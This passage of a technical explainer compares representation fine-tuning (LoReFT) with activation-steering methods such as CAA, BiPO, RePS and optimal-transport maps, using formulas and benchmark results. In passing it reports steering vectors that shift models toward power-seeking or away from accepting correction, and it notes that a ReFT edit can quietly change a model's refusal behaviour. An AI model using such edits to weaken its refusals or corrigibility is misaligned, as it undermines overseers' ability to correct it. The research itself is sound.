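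3. The loss is the cross-entropy, −Σ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁), which adds up the negative logarithms of these probabilities. An answer of two tokens with probabilities 0.5 and 0.1 has a loss of 0.69 + 2.30, or about 3.0.
4. Gradient descent changes *R*, *W* and *b* to reduce the loss.

This objective uses neither a source input nor a rejected answer. For classification tasks, the target is a label, which a small classifier predicts from the final vector of the first token. Training adjusts the classifier and the edit together.

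The developer also has to choose which token positions and layers to edit. The paper applies edits to the first few and last few tokens of the prompt in the chosen layers. With five tokens at each end, a 50-token prompt gets edits at positions 1–5 and 46–50. Positions within a layer can share one edit or have separate ones. The team found that editing several positions always worked better than editing one, but editing too many could slow training. They advise starting with all layers and a low rank, such as 4, and then trying fewer layers.

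Representation fine-tuning edits hidden representations only at prompt positions, so the edits affect the reply's tokens only through attention. As a result, the extra computation does not grow with the length of the prompt or the reply. Some extra computation always remains, because the edits can't be merged into the model's weights as LoRA's updates can.

A LoReFT edit of rank *r* on *d*-dimensional activations has *r*(2*d* + 1) parameters, which is 32,772 for rank 4 and 4,096 dimensions. (*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), a paper on training steering vectors, gives the count as 2*rd* + 1, which is correct only for rank 1.) Rank-8 LoReFT in all 32 layers of LLaMA-7B, with one shared edit per layer, has about 2.1 million parameters, or 0.031% of the model. The LoRA adapter in the LoReFT paper's comparison had 0.826%.

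With so few parameters to train, a handful of demonstrations can be enough to change how a model responds. One trial in the ReFT paper used five prompts, including "What's 2+2?" and "Why is the sky blue?", paired with replies from GOODY-2, a chatbot that refuses to answer almost anything. Training a single rank-4 edit at layer 15 of Llama-2-Chat, applied to the last prompt token, took less than 30 seconds. When asked whether people find poodles or doodles cuter, the edited model replied that this was a matter of personal preference and warned against swaying opinions. The paper gives only sample replies for this trial and no score.

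Another trial used a single training example, with a short made-up code as the prompt and the opening of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* as the target. The edit was the overwriting form without *W*, at rank 1, which has 4,097 parameters on LLaMA-7B. After 1,000 passes over the example, the model could reproduce up to 2,048 tokens of the book without a mistake, and this held for edits at most layers. When the target was random tokens, it could reproduce no more than 128. The team suspects that the model had already seen the book in its original training, in which case the edit mostly had to retrieve text already stored in the weights.

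These trials also show how much ReFT differs from DAS, the method it grew out of. DAS is used to find a value that the network already computes and uses. A LoReFT edit only has to make the target answer probable, and the ReFT paper suggests that the method may be powerful because it creates new causal pathways in the model. The silent pathways that Makelov and colleagues found in DAS experiments would be a defect in an explanation, but they may help a LoReFT edit work.

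### The results of 2024

The ReFT paper compared LoReFT with other fine-tuning methods on four kinds of task. The models it used are now several generations old, so the scores are mainly useful as evidence of what models could learn from demonstrations alone.

| Task | Model | LoReFT | DiReFT | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense reasoning, 8 tests | LLaMA-7B | 80.2 | 79.0 | 74.7 |
| | LLaMA-13B | 83.3 | 82.2 | 80.5 |
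| | Llama-3 8B | 86.6 | 85.4 | 80.8 |
| Arithmetic reasoning, 4 tests | LLaMA-7B | 42.6 | 40.6 | 46.9 |
| | LLaMA-13B | 49.6 | 48.0 | 51.1 |
| Instruction-following | Llama-2 7B | 85.6 | 84.9 | 81.5 |
| Language understanding (GLUE), 8 tests | RoBERTa-base | 84.2 | 83.2 | 84.7 |
| | RoBERTa-large | 88.2 | 87.4 | 88.1 |

For commonsense reasoning, the team trained on about 170,000 multiple-choice questions, with the correct choice as the target. LoReFT's advantage over LoRA on LLaMA-7B varies by test. About a third of it comes from HellaSwag, where the model picks the right ending for a text. LoReFT scored 93.1 there and LoRA 78.1. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the two were less than half a point apart. DoRA, a refinement of LoRA, averaged 78.1 across the tests, about two points behind LoReFT. The team took the other methods' scores from earlier papers and trained LoReFT for more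 passes over the data. With the same number of passes, LoReFT still averaged 79.5.

LoReFT did worse on arithmetic, especially on GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems (26.0 against 37.5 on LLaMA-7B). The targets were worked solutions written by a language model. The team attributes the result partly to the edits acting only on the prompt, so that their influence fades as the solution grows longer, and partly to the task being harder overall. Matching the number of training passes lowered LoReFT's average to 39.3.

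For instruction-following, the team fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on Ultrafeedback, a set of instructions with responses, and had GPT-4 compare the results with those of an older OpenAI model. The table gives the share of comparisons each method won. LoReFT used 0.0039% of the model's parameters and LoRA 0.1245%. The team then repeated the LoReFT run with only 1,000 examples, one sixty-fourth of the data. This took 18 minutes on one A100 processor and gave a win rate of 81.9%, level with LoRA trained on the full dataset. One benchmark with an AI judge is weak evidence for a general claim about data efficiency. Still, a thousand ordinary demonstrations were enough in this run to teach a base model to follow instructions about as well as competing methods did.

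### Later variants

Since 2024, researchers have used ReFT as both a component and a baseline. The review *From Weights to Activations* (2026) rates it positively for reliability, generalisation and specificity, based mostly on the original ReFT paper's results. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* calls rank-4 LoReFT a competitive baseline on the steering benchmark AxBench.

Several projects try to fix ReFT's weakness in multi-step reasoning. *Bias-Restrained Prefix Representation Finetuning for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) defines ReFT differently from the original paper, as an edit that multiplies each coordinate of the activation by a learned number and adds a constant. The original paper attributes this edit to an earlier method, RED, and prefers to classify it as an adapter because it acts on every token. Another variant, CRFT, chooses which representations to edit by analysing how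 information flows through a chain of reasoning. *HEFT* (2025) uses ReFT in a coarse-to-fine scheme for the same kind of task. It prints the LoReFT formula with *W*(*Rh*) in place of *Wh*. Taken literally, this would be a narrower method, because the new value could depend only on the part of the activation already in the subspace.

Researchers have also combined several edits. The ReFT team trained one half of a rank-8 subspace to complete sentences in German and the other half to follow English instructions. With both halves switched on, the model answered English questions in German. The team showed only a few sample answers, and *From Weights to Activations* still describes systematic evaluation of combined ReFT modules as limited. *HEFT* mentions a later method, CS-ReFT, that deals with interference between skills.

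ReFT-r1 reduces the edit to a single direction *w* for each concept. *HyperSteer* (2025) describes the method as using this direction both to detect the concept and to steer towards it. To detect the concept, it takes the dot product of *w* with the activation at each token and sets negative scores to zero. To steer, it averages the highest scores and adds *w*, scaled by that average, to the activations. ReFT-r1 comes from AxBench, so it is trained on the labelled instructions and responses described earlier.

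A LoReFT edit trained for a harmless task can change the subspace of the activation that makes a model refuse dangerous requests, since nothing in the formula protects it. *RefusalGuard* (2026) keeps the formula and adds a constraint for that subspace. *FedReFT* (2025) adapts ReFT to federated learning, in which many participants train together without pooling their data, and needs a new rule for merging their edits. *Beyond Parameter Finetuning* (2026) uses LoReFT outside language, to classify the nodes of a graph.

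ReFT did worst in a comparison by Adila and colleagues, whose own edit consistently outperformed it and came within 0.2–0.9% of full fine-tuning on average. They attribute the advantage to where their edit acts, which is on the output of the whole block, whereas earlier methods act on isolated pathways. But ReFT as published also edits the residual stream, so some other difference, such as the form of the edit or the positions it covers, may explain part of the gap.

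### The claim that ReFT needs counterfactuals

*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, Valentino Maiorca's thesis, makes the claim most clearly, saying that ReFT requires each target sample to be a counterfactual of a source sample. Here, the source is the text whose activations the edit changes, which DAS would call the base. Maiorca uses this requirement to distinguish ReFT from LinEAS, a method that learns transport maps from unpaired sets. *Representation Finetuning for Continual Learning* (2026) says more vaguely that methods like ReFT modify representations "using counterfactual information".

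ReFT's published objective does not require counterfactual pairs, meaning pairs whose members differ in one chosen variable. It needs a prompt and a target answer, and the two need not be versions of each other. For example, the prompt can be "What's 2+2?" and the target a refusal to answer, or the prompt can be a made-up code and the target the first chapters of a novel.

Others who have worked with ReFT describe it the same way. Adila and colleagues count it among the methods that "minimize a standard fine-tuning loss". *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (2025), which builds on ReFT, describes the edits as steering hidden states to produce the target outputs. *From Weights to Activations* rates ReFT's data needs as comparable to those of parameter-efficient fine-tuning methods such as LoRA. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*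 (2026) compared methods on 11 tasks, training DiReFT and LoRA on the same dataset with the same objective. Only the steering-vector methods used an additional dataset, from which they extracted their directions.

LoReFT could not even use most counterfactual input pairs. In the earlier example, the base is "4+2+8=" and the variable is the partial sum. The label is 12 + 8 = 20 if the source is "3+9+7=", and 2 + 8 = 10 if the source is "1+1+5=". DII can produce both answers because it receives a different *Rs* for each source. LoReFT receives only the base's activation, which is the same in both cases, so it makes the same edit and the model gives the same answer. Training on both labels could at best teach the model to divide its probability between 20 and 10.

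The conflict disappears if every source supplies the same value, for example if the tone always changes to polite. But then the edit can learn that value as a constant, so it doesn't need the source. Without their sources, the counterfactual pairs that LoReFT can use are demonstrations, each consisting of a prompt and the answer the model should give.

### Where the claim may come from

ReFT descends from a method that uses counterfactual inputs. The *ReFT* paper starts from distributed interchange intervention (DII), which it defines with a "counterfactual source representation", and then replaces the source with a learned function. Later papers have kept the notation. For example, *Beyond Parameter Finetuning* still writes *Rs* = *Wh* + *b*, although its edit uses no source representation *s*.

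An early version of the LinEAS paper, *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025), points to the same origin. Its review of related work mentions a 2024 method by Wu and colleagues that uses a low-rank projection to "exchange information with a counterfactual representation". This describes DII well but not LoReFT, which exchanges nothing with a second representation. The statement in the thesis may have come from the LinEAS sentence, though the texts alone do not prove it.

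The statement in the thesis would be too strict even for DAS, since a base and a source need not be matched. Its description of a target sample as a counterfactual of the source sample sounds more like a toxic sentence paired with an inoffensive rewording, and neither method needs such pairs.

The abstract of the conference version, *LinEAS*, defines "unpaired" differently again, as "without explicit preference", so the opposite would be preference pairs. ReFT's objective doesn't need those either.

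A more charitable reading is that "paired" means only that each input comes with its own output. The thesis's own example of a task for which counterfactual data matter is translation, where an English sentence and its German version make a natural pair. In ordinary fine-tuning, the English sentence would be the prompt and the German version the target. On this reading, ReFT does need paired data, as does every form of supervised fine-tuning, and the mistake would be the word "counterfactual".

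Some methods that count as "ReFT" in a broad sense do compare inputs. The *ReFT* paper shows that its general definition covers several older methods. One is activation addition, which subtracts the activations for two contrasting prompts and adds the difference to other activations. Another, from representation engineering, finds a direction *a* by comparing the activations for pairs of prompts, then removes some or all of an activation's component along *a*. The paper calls this second method a special case of LoReFT. If *a* has length one, the method is the LoReFT formula with *R* = *a*, *b* = 0 and *W* = (1 − *c*)*a*, where *c* is the share removed.

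But the prompt pairs in these methods have no expected output, so they are at most contrast pairs. In one version of representation engineering, the researchers pair the prompts at random. The shape of an edit also doesn't determine the data used to find it. Contrast pairs can produce a LoReFT-shaped edit, but the method that the paper trains and tests under that name doesn't learn its edit from them.

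### The claim that ReFT needs preference labels

ReFT does not need preference pairs or human-written answers. *AntiPaSTO* (Clark, 2026) incorrectly lists it among methods that "require human-labeled preference pairs", in contrast to the paper's own steering method, which needs only two contrasting words from a human. ReFT's loss uses one answer per prompt and no rejected answer. The same edits can be trained on preference pairs, but that takes a different loss. In the original ReFT experiments, a language model wrote the arithmetic solutions and a chatbot supplied the refusals.

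The Ultrafeedback run comes closest to Clark's description. The dataset's makers collected several responses to each instruction and scored them for qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness. A kind of preference therefore helped determine which responses the model learned from, but each ReFT training example contained only an instruction and a response.

Clark's concern still applies to ReFT. *AntiPaSTO* argues that people will be unable to judge the outputs of models more capable than themselves, and that training on such judgements then rewards a model for seeming right. ReFT also needs a person or program to check each target answer. If nobody can tell whether an answer is honest, it is no better as a demonstration than as the preferred half of a pair. Clark is therefore right to classify ReFT as supervised, even if the objection to the word "preference" holds.

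### What two piles of sentences lack

The thesis is also right that data for making a model less toxic often doesn't suit ReFT. For example, Rodríguez and colleagues gave every method in their toxicity experiment the same 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. A method that compares two distributions can use these sentences directly, but ReFT's loss requires prompts paired with answers, which this data doesn't contain.

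One could turn the non-toxic sentences into demonstrations by cutting each in half and using the opening as the prompt and the rest as the target. That would satisfy the objective, but it would leave the toxic sentences unused and train the edit on harmless openings, where it is needed least. Cutting the toxic sentences the same way would train the model to complete them as written.

The collection lacks acceptable continuations for its toxic openings. A person or another language model can write them without a non-toxic version of each opening or a causal model of toxicity. Writing continuations for 32 openings takes an afternoon at most and produces an ordinary set of demonstrations.

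## How are edits learned from pairs of answers or prompts?

Contrast pairs and preference pairs include an unwanted answer as well as the wanted answer found in a demonstration. A method can compare activations for the two answers, which requires no training, or it can train an edit on both.

### Averaging activation differences

Contrastive activation addition (CAA), the method of Panickssery and colleagues, compares activations for the multiple-choice pairs described earlier, which differ only in the final answer letter. A program records the frozen model's activation at that letter after a chosen layer. The steering vector is the average difference over *n* pairs:

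*v* = (1/*n*) Σ [*a*(*p*, *c*⁺) − *a*(*p*, *c*⁻)].

Here *p* is the question, *c*⁺ the letter of the wanted answer, *c*⁻ the letter of the unwanted one, and *a* the recorded activation. Suppose the activations in one pair are (3, 1) for the polite answer and (1, 2) for the blunt one, and in another pair they are (0, 4) and (−2, 1). Subtracting the blunt activation from the polite one gives (2, −1) and (2, 3), which average to (2, 1). The first coordinate of the difference is the same in both pairs, so averaging preserves it, while the second has opposite signs and partly cancels out.

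When the model later answers a user, the program adds *m* × *v* to the activation at every position after the user's prompt. The developer chooses the multiplier *m* at run time. In the example, *m* = 2 adds (4, 2) and makes replies more polite, and *m* = −1 adds (−2, −1) and makes them blunter. The developer also has to test which layer to edit. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer on held-out questions and found the strongest effect around layer 13 in Llama 2 7B Chat.

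On 50 held-out questions about accepting correction, Llama 2 13B Chat gave the accepting answer an average probability of 0.57. Adding the vector raised this to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered it to 0.45. The method worked less well for sycophancy, meaning agreement with whatever the user believes, where the probability was 0.63 without the vector and 0.60 with it. The vectors also affected free-text answers, but large multipliers made the writing worse. At multipliers of 1 and −1, the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, stayed between 0.57 and 0.65, compared with 0.63 for the unedited model.

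The activation comes from an appended letter, so it may not reflect how the model would behave when writing its own answer. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, checked this by letting the model continue after the letter. In one question, somebody has found buried gold and can either keep it secretly or report it. When the researchers appended "(A)", the option to keep the gold, and added CAA's wealth-seeking vector, Llama 2 7B Chat still advised against keeping it.

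Panickssery and colleagues report that the same model typically justifies the letter it was given, even when the answer is sycophantic. This is compatible with what Cao and colleagues observed, because they saw the mismatch mainly with options that describe unethical conduct, which this model's safety training discourages. The objection should matter much less for politeness.

### Training a vector on both answers

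Bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO), which Cao and colleagues propose instead, trains the vector. It adapts direct preference optimization (DPO), a way of fine-tuning a model's weights on preference pairs. Each training example has a question *q* without answer options, a complete answer *r*₁ that shows the target behaviour, and a complete answer *r*₂ that shows the opposite. For either answer, the gain from the edit is

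*G*(*r*) = log *p*(*r* | *q*, edited) − log *p*(*r* | *q*, unedited),

and the loss is

−log σ(*d*β[*G*(*r*₁) − *G*(*r*₂)]).

The logistic function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a constant, here 0.1. The direction *d* is 1 or −1, chosen at random at each step, and the edit adds *dv* to the activations. Training makes the target answer more likely relative to its opposite when *d* is 1 and does the reverse when *d* is −1, which subtracts the vector, so the same vector comes to work in both directions.

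Suppose the unedited model gives the target answer a log-probability of −30 and the opposite answer −10. Before training, *v* is zero, so both gains are zero and the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. If the edit changes the log-probabilities to −20 and −15, the gains are 10 and −5, and the loss falls to −log σ(0.1 × 15) = 0.20. Most of the loss is gone, but the target answer is still about 150 times less probable than its opposite. This can happen because BiPO's loss measures changes relative to the unedited model's log-probabilities.

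Cao and colleagues trained vectors for several personas on Llama 2 7B Chat and had GPT-4 rate the answers from 1 to 4. For power-seeking, the average rating was 1.67 without an edit, 2.38 with the vector added and 1.20 with it subtracted. For every persona, they report a wider range of effects than CAA achieved. The edits barely changed accuracy on MMLU, which was 0.459 without them and between 0.454 and 0.460 with them. They also trained a LoRA adapter with DPO for power-seeking, which, unlike the vector, could not be reversed by changing its sign.

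Later researchers have used BiPO on larger models and changed parts of it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes training 32 vectors on Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, using preference pairs of relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding answers. *Letting Tutor Personas Speak Up for LLMs* (2026) replaces the random direction with a learned strength for each tutor, so that several tutors share one vector. At full strength, this vector made the tutor's turns longer. An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so long answers can contribute larger differences to the loss than short ones.

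### RePS, term by term

Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS) avoids that problem by dividing by the length of the answer. Wu and colleagues introduced it in their 2025 paper on representation steering, mainly for behaviour that the unedited model would almost never show. In one of their preference pairs, the instruction is "What is a Fixed asset in finance?" and the concept is biochemical compounds. The preferred answer compares a fixed asset to a protein structure, and the rejected one is an ordinary definition. Few readers would choose the first answer, but "preferred" here refers only to the answer that training makes more probable.

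Wu and colleagues argue that an objective tied to the unedited model holds back an edit of this kind. Their own objective has a part for the edit applied positively and a part for the edit applied negatively:

Δ⁺ = (β⁺/|*s*|) log *p*₊(*s*) − (1/|*o*|) log *p*₊(*o*)

Δ⁻ = (β⁻/|*o*|) log *p*₋(*o*) − (1/|*s*|) log *p*₋(*s*)

loss = −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻)

The terms are as follows.

- *s* is the steered answer, *o* is the original answer, and |*s*| and |*o*| are their lengths in tokens.
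- *p*₊ is the probability of an answer, given the instruction, under the positive edit. For a steering vector *w*, this edit adds *f* × *w*, with the strength *f* drawn at random from a fixed list (2 to 20 for the Gemma-2 models).
- *p*₋ is the probability under the negative edit, which removes the activation's component along *w* if that component is positive. With *w* = (0.6, 0.8), it changes (1, 0) to (0.64, −0.48) and leaves (−1, 0) alone.
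- β⁺ is log *p*(*o*) − log *p*(*s*) under the unedited model, or 1 if that is larger. It gives more weight to a steered answer that the model finds improbable.
- β⁻ is the same with *s* and *o* exchanged, and is usually 1.

Training teaches the model to favor the steered answer when the edit is on and the original answer when the edit is reversed. The method is only partly "reference-free", because both weights come from the unedited model's probabilities. Unlike BiPO, though, it does not subtract a baseline from that model to measure progress.

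If both answers in the earlier example have ten tokens, then β⁺ = 30 − 10 = 20. With edited log-probabilities of −20 for the steered answer and −15 for the original, Δ⁺ = 20 × (−2) + 1.5 = −38.5, and the positive part of the loss is about 38.5, compared with 0.20 for BiPO's loss at the same point. When Δ⁺ is this negative, −log σ(Δ⁺) is almost exactly −Δ⁺, so the positive part amounts to ordinary language modelling on the steered answer, with a weight of 20, plus a penalty on the original answer, with a weight of 1. For very improbable answers, RePS is therefore close to training on demonstrations. This fits Wu and colleagues' finding that vectors trained with RePS and with language modelling point in similar directions.

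RePS extends to LoRA and LoReFT by multiplying the change that each makes by a strength α. LoReFT becomes

Φ(*h*) = *h* + α*R*ᵀ(*Wh* + *b* − *Rh*),

and LoRA replaces *W* with *W* + α*AB*ᵀ. Training draws α from 0.2 to 2 for the positive edit. These edits have no single direction to remove, so the negative edit uses a negative α instead.

### How much the rejected answer helps

Wu and colleagues tested the three kinds of edit on concepts from AxBench, the steering benchmark, with 72 preference pairs per concept. Each Gemma-2 test covered 500 concepts, and each Gemma-3 test covered 100. Every combination of edit and objective had the same tuning budget on a given model, with an exception noted below. A language model judged how well each answer expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluently it read. The table gives the combined score, which ranges from 0 to 2.

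| Edit | Objective | Gemma-2 2B, layer 10 | Gemma-2 9B, layer 20 | Gemma-3 12B | Gemma-3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector | BiPO | 0.199 | 0.217 | – | – |
| | Language modelling | 0.663 | 0.788 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| | RePS | 0.756 | 0.892 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | BiPO | 0.149 | 0.209 | – | – |
| | Language modelling | 0.710 | 0.578 | 0.943 | 0.974 |
| | RePS | 0.798 | 0.631 | 0.950 | 0.982 |
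| LoReFT, rank 4 | BiPO | 0.077 | 0.075 | – | – |
| | Language modelling | 0.768 | 0.722 | 0.714 | 0.129 |
| | RePS | 0.758 | 0.757 | 0.651 | 0.436 |
| None (prompting) | – | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.486 | 1.547 |

RePS does better than language modelling in every comparison where the two objectives are used to train vectors or LoRA, though by very little on the larger models. With LoReFT, language modelling does better in two comparisons. Wu and colleagues found it impractical to tune LoReFT on Gemma-3 27B, so the LoReFT scores for that model are weak evidence about either objective.

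BiPO's low scores are harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues trained it at a fixed strength of 1, but varied the strength for the other objectives. This choice can greatly affect a vector's scores. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* lists scores of 0.072 and 0.024 on the two Gemma-2 tests for vectors trained by language modelling at a fixed strength of 1. The fixed strength could therefore explain BiPO's low scores with vectors. It cannot explain BiPO's low scores with LoReFT, because LoReFT scored 0.701 and 0.777 in an earlier run that used demonstrations and did not vary the strength. The concepts are also much further from the model's usual answers than the personas on which Cao and colleagues tested BiPO.

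*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* also compares training objectives again, using vectors whose strength is learned together with their direction. Preference training raised the score by 0.03 to 0.07 in all six comparisons, on Gemma-2 2B and 9B and on Qwen2.5 32B. Applying the vector to four prompt tokens instead of every token raised it by 0.02 to 0.13. On Qwen2.5 32B, a four-token vector trained without rejected answers scored 1.049, while an every-token vector trained with them scored 0.982. Rejected answers help, but a developer who has only demonstrations may gain more by choosing better token positions.

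Preference training can also make side effects worse. Gemma-2 9B solved 93% of the problems in a short version of the school mathematics test GSM8K. With an every-token vector, it solved 8.6% when the vector was trained by language modelling and 4.2% when it was trained on preferences. With a four-token vector, it solved 68.4% and 66.8%. Some loss may be unavoidable when a model has to bring an unrelated concept into a calculation, since a prompt with the same request also lowered the score, to 88.6%. Preference-trained vectors can therefore impair a model's abilities, even though MMLU scores stayed nearly constant with the BiPO personas.

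*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares all three approaches on Gemma-2 2B at layer 20. A vector made by averaging, as in CAA, raised the concept score by 0.31 on the scale from 0 to 2, RePS by 0.92 and LoReFT by 1.21. LoReFT also reduced relevance and fluency less than RePS did (0.42 against 0.48 for relevance, 0.04 against 0.17 for fluency). Wu and colleagues had found that, on the same model and layer, LoReFT with language modelling scored higher than a RePS vector (0.790 against 0.606). On Gemma-3 12B the order is reversed, so the best form of edit seems to depend on the model as well as on the data.

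### Matching a distribution instead of an answer

Concept DAS (ICLR 2026) keeps the swap from DAS but changes the training objective. DAS maximises the probability of one expected answer, whereas Concept DAS brings the edited model's whole output distribution close to a counterfactual distribution, the one expected if the concept were changed.

The measure of closeness is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For distributions *P* and *Q* with the average *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2, it is

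JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log(*Q*/*M*).

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two distributions is zero when they are equal and never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. Suppose a polite reply would continue with "might" with probability 0.6 and "may" with probability 0.4. Training on a reply that contains "might" keeps pushing its probability towards 1. At a probability of 1, the divergence from the target would be 0.16, so distribution matching would push the probability back towards 0.6 rather than train the edit to suppress other good wordings.

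The method needs a base, a source and the counterfactual distribution. A model has to provide the distribution, because nobody can write down a probability for every token in a vocabulary. In the running example, the distribution could be the probabilities that the frozen model computes after "Answer politely". Nobody then has to choose one polite wording as the label, which was the difficult step in making a counterfactual input pair for tone. But this assumes that the model already responds to the request. A language model can write the matched prompts, as long as they differ in the intended concept and little else.

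The reported results are mixed. Concept DAS does not always outperform preference-trained edits, but it may benefit more from larger models.

### Who writes the pairs

People wrote many of the earlier pairs, and language models wrote most of the recent ones.

| Work | Kind of pair | Who or what wrote the answers | Number per behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panickssery and colleagues (CAA) | Contrast pairs | Mainly people, for an Anthropic test set; GPT-4 for hallucination and refusal | 290–1,000 |
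| Cao and colleagues (BiPO), personas | Preference pairs | Taken from Anthropic's published test sets | 307–642 |
| Wu and colleagues (RePS) | Preference pairs | GPT-4o mini for the steered answers, a language model for the originals | 72 |
| Yang and colleagues | Two answers to one instruction, usable as either kind | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72 |

Existing data can sometimes supply preference pairs. TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong, lists several correct and several incorrect answers to each question. Cao and colleagues paired any correct answer with any incorrect one, which gave them preference pairs without writing new answers.

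When a language model writes the pairs, a person only has to name the behaviour and ask for one answer that shows it and one that doesn't. In the RePS experiments, even the names came from a public list of machine-written descriptions of features inside Gemma-2. In the same experiments, Wu and colleagues had a language model examine a trained vector's failures and write new examples to correct them, but this improved the results only minimally.

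Generated pairs can still contain unintended regularities. For concepts related to mathematics, AxBench took its training instructions from mathematics datasets, but its test instructions were general requests. Wu and colleagues suspected that this mismatch lowered the scores of trained edits, and drew all instructions from the general pool for the Gemma-3 models. The answer letters in CAA, noted earlier, are another such regularity. Panickssery and colleagues could separate the activations by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers. A vector taken from an earlier layer may therefore carry little of the behaviour, even if the questions are well written.

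The model that writes the training answers can also affect the evaluation. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, GPT-4o mini both wrote the training answers and graded the results, so an edit could score well partly by imitating GPT-4o mini's way of expressing a concept. Yang and colleagues made this less likely by using DeepSeek-V3.2 to write the answers and GPT-4o mini only to grade.

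## How are edits learned from two unpaired sets of examples?

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) averages the activation differences within its pairs. An average of differences equals the difference between two averages, so shuffling the pairs would not change the vector. In the earlier example, the polite activations (3, 1) and (0, 4) average (1.5, 2.5), and the blunt ones, (1, 2) and (−2, 1), average (−0.5, 1.5). Subtracting gives (2, 1), as before. Matched texts still help because whatever both members of a pair share cancels out, but the calculation doesn't require pairs. It can also be run on 500 polite emails and 300 blunt lines of film dialogue.

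Several methods learn an edit from two unpaired sets of texts. The edit changes the activations of the source set (the "base" in DAS terminology) to resemble those of the target set. The methods differ mainly in how close the resemblance must be.

### Matching the averages

The simplest method, difference in means, asks only that the edited source activations have the same average as the target activations. If *m*ₛ and *m*ₜ are the two averages, the edit is

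Φ(*h*) = *h* + (*m*ₜ − *m*ₛ).

Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues (2024) proved in *Representation Surgery* that no affine edit (a matrix multiplication plus a shift) can match the averages with less change to the activations than adding the same vector to all of them. This is because the average squared distance that the activations move equals the squared length of their average movement plus the variance of the movements. Matching the averages fixes the first term, and the second is zero when every activation moves by the same vector.

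Once the averages match, no linear classifier can separate the two sets better than a constant guess. A non-linear classifier still might, for example if one set is more spread out. Singh and colleagues contrast this kind of edit with concept erasure, which removes the distinction between the two sets instead of moving one onto the other. A model that could no longer distinguish toxic text from other text might generate more toxic text.

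### Using a classifier's direction

Inference-time intervention (ITI) starts from a classifier instead of an average. To make LLaMA-7B more truthful, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, edited the outputs of its attention heads, which work in parallel within the attention part of each layer. They used TruthfulQA, whose 817 questions yielded 5,918 question-answer pairs, each labeled true or false.

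1. For each head, record its output *x* at the last token of every question-answer pair and train a linear classifier, σ(θ · *x*), to predict the label. The best head reached 83.3% accuracy on held-out examples, while many heads did no better than chance.
2. Keep the most accurate heads. Li and colleagues settled on 48.
3. While the model writes, add *ασ*θ to the output of each chosen head. Here θ has length one, *σ* is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along θ, and *α* sets the strength.

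The true and false answers share their questions, so the two sets are partly matched, but the classifier uses only the true and false labels, not the matching. The edit adds the same vector every time, so a developer can store it in the model's bias terms and run the model at its original speed.

A direction that separates two sets well is not necessarily the best one to move along. Li and colleagues also tried the difference in means in place of the classifier's direction, θ. On a score that combines truthfulness and informativeness, the unedited model got 30.5%, θ got 34.8% and the difference in means got 42.3%, so they used the difference in means for their other experiments. It may have scored higher because classifiers give more weight to coordinates with little noise. Suppose the sets lie 10 units apart along a very noisy coordinate and 1 unit apart along a very steady one. The classifier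 relies mostly on the steady coordinate, so moving the activations along its direction leaves most of the 10-unit gap in place.

### Matching the spread as well

Optimal transport, the theory of turning one distribution into another with the least movement, can match more than averages. It uses a coupling, a rule that pairs source items with target items. A person supplies this rule when the texts are matched, but optimal transport computes it from the positions of the points by minimizing the average squared distance between paired items.

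For two Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions, the best map has a closed form. Let Σₛ and Σₜ be the covariance matrices, which record how much each coordinate varies and how the coordinates vary together, and let *Q* be the matrix square root of Σₛ. Then

*T*(*h*) = *m*ₜ + *A*(*h* − *m*ₛ), with *A* = *Q*⁻¹ √(*Q*Σₜ*Q*) *Q*⁻¹.

The map subtracts the source average from each activation, multiplies the result by *A*, and adds the target average. *A* stretches and shears the source activations so that their covariance matches that of the target set. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, *A* only stretches. With source variances of 1 and 4 and target variances of 4 and 4, it doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. If the two covariances are equal, *A* has no effect and the map only adds the difference in means. Singh and colleagues derived the same formula without assuming bell-shaped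 distributions, by finding the affine edit that matches both averages and covariances with the least change.

*SAKE* (Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues, 2025) uses this map to update facts that a model has memorised, such as who the US president is. The method uses a collection of prompts that the new fact should affect, including paraphrases and implications such as "The son of the US president is". The source activations come from these prompts alone, and the target activations come from the same prompts with added text that makes the unedited model give the new answer. Each source activation therefore has a matching target, but the matching does not affect the edit because the formula uses only the averages and covariances. At run time, the program applies the map only if a new prompt lies within a chosen distance of the centre of the collected prompts.

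The Gaussian map needs a lot of data. A covariance matrix for 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million distinct entries. With only 32 source texts, the centred activations span at most 31 dimensions, so Σₛ has no inverse and the formula fails without some extra assumption.

### Fitting one coordinate at a time

Linear activation transport (Linear-AcT) avoids covariances by treating each coordinate of the activation separately. In *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024) first average each text's activations over its tokens, which leaves one number per coordinate for each text. Because each coordinate is one-dimensional, the best coupling matches the smallest value in one set of examples with the smallest in the other, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on.

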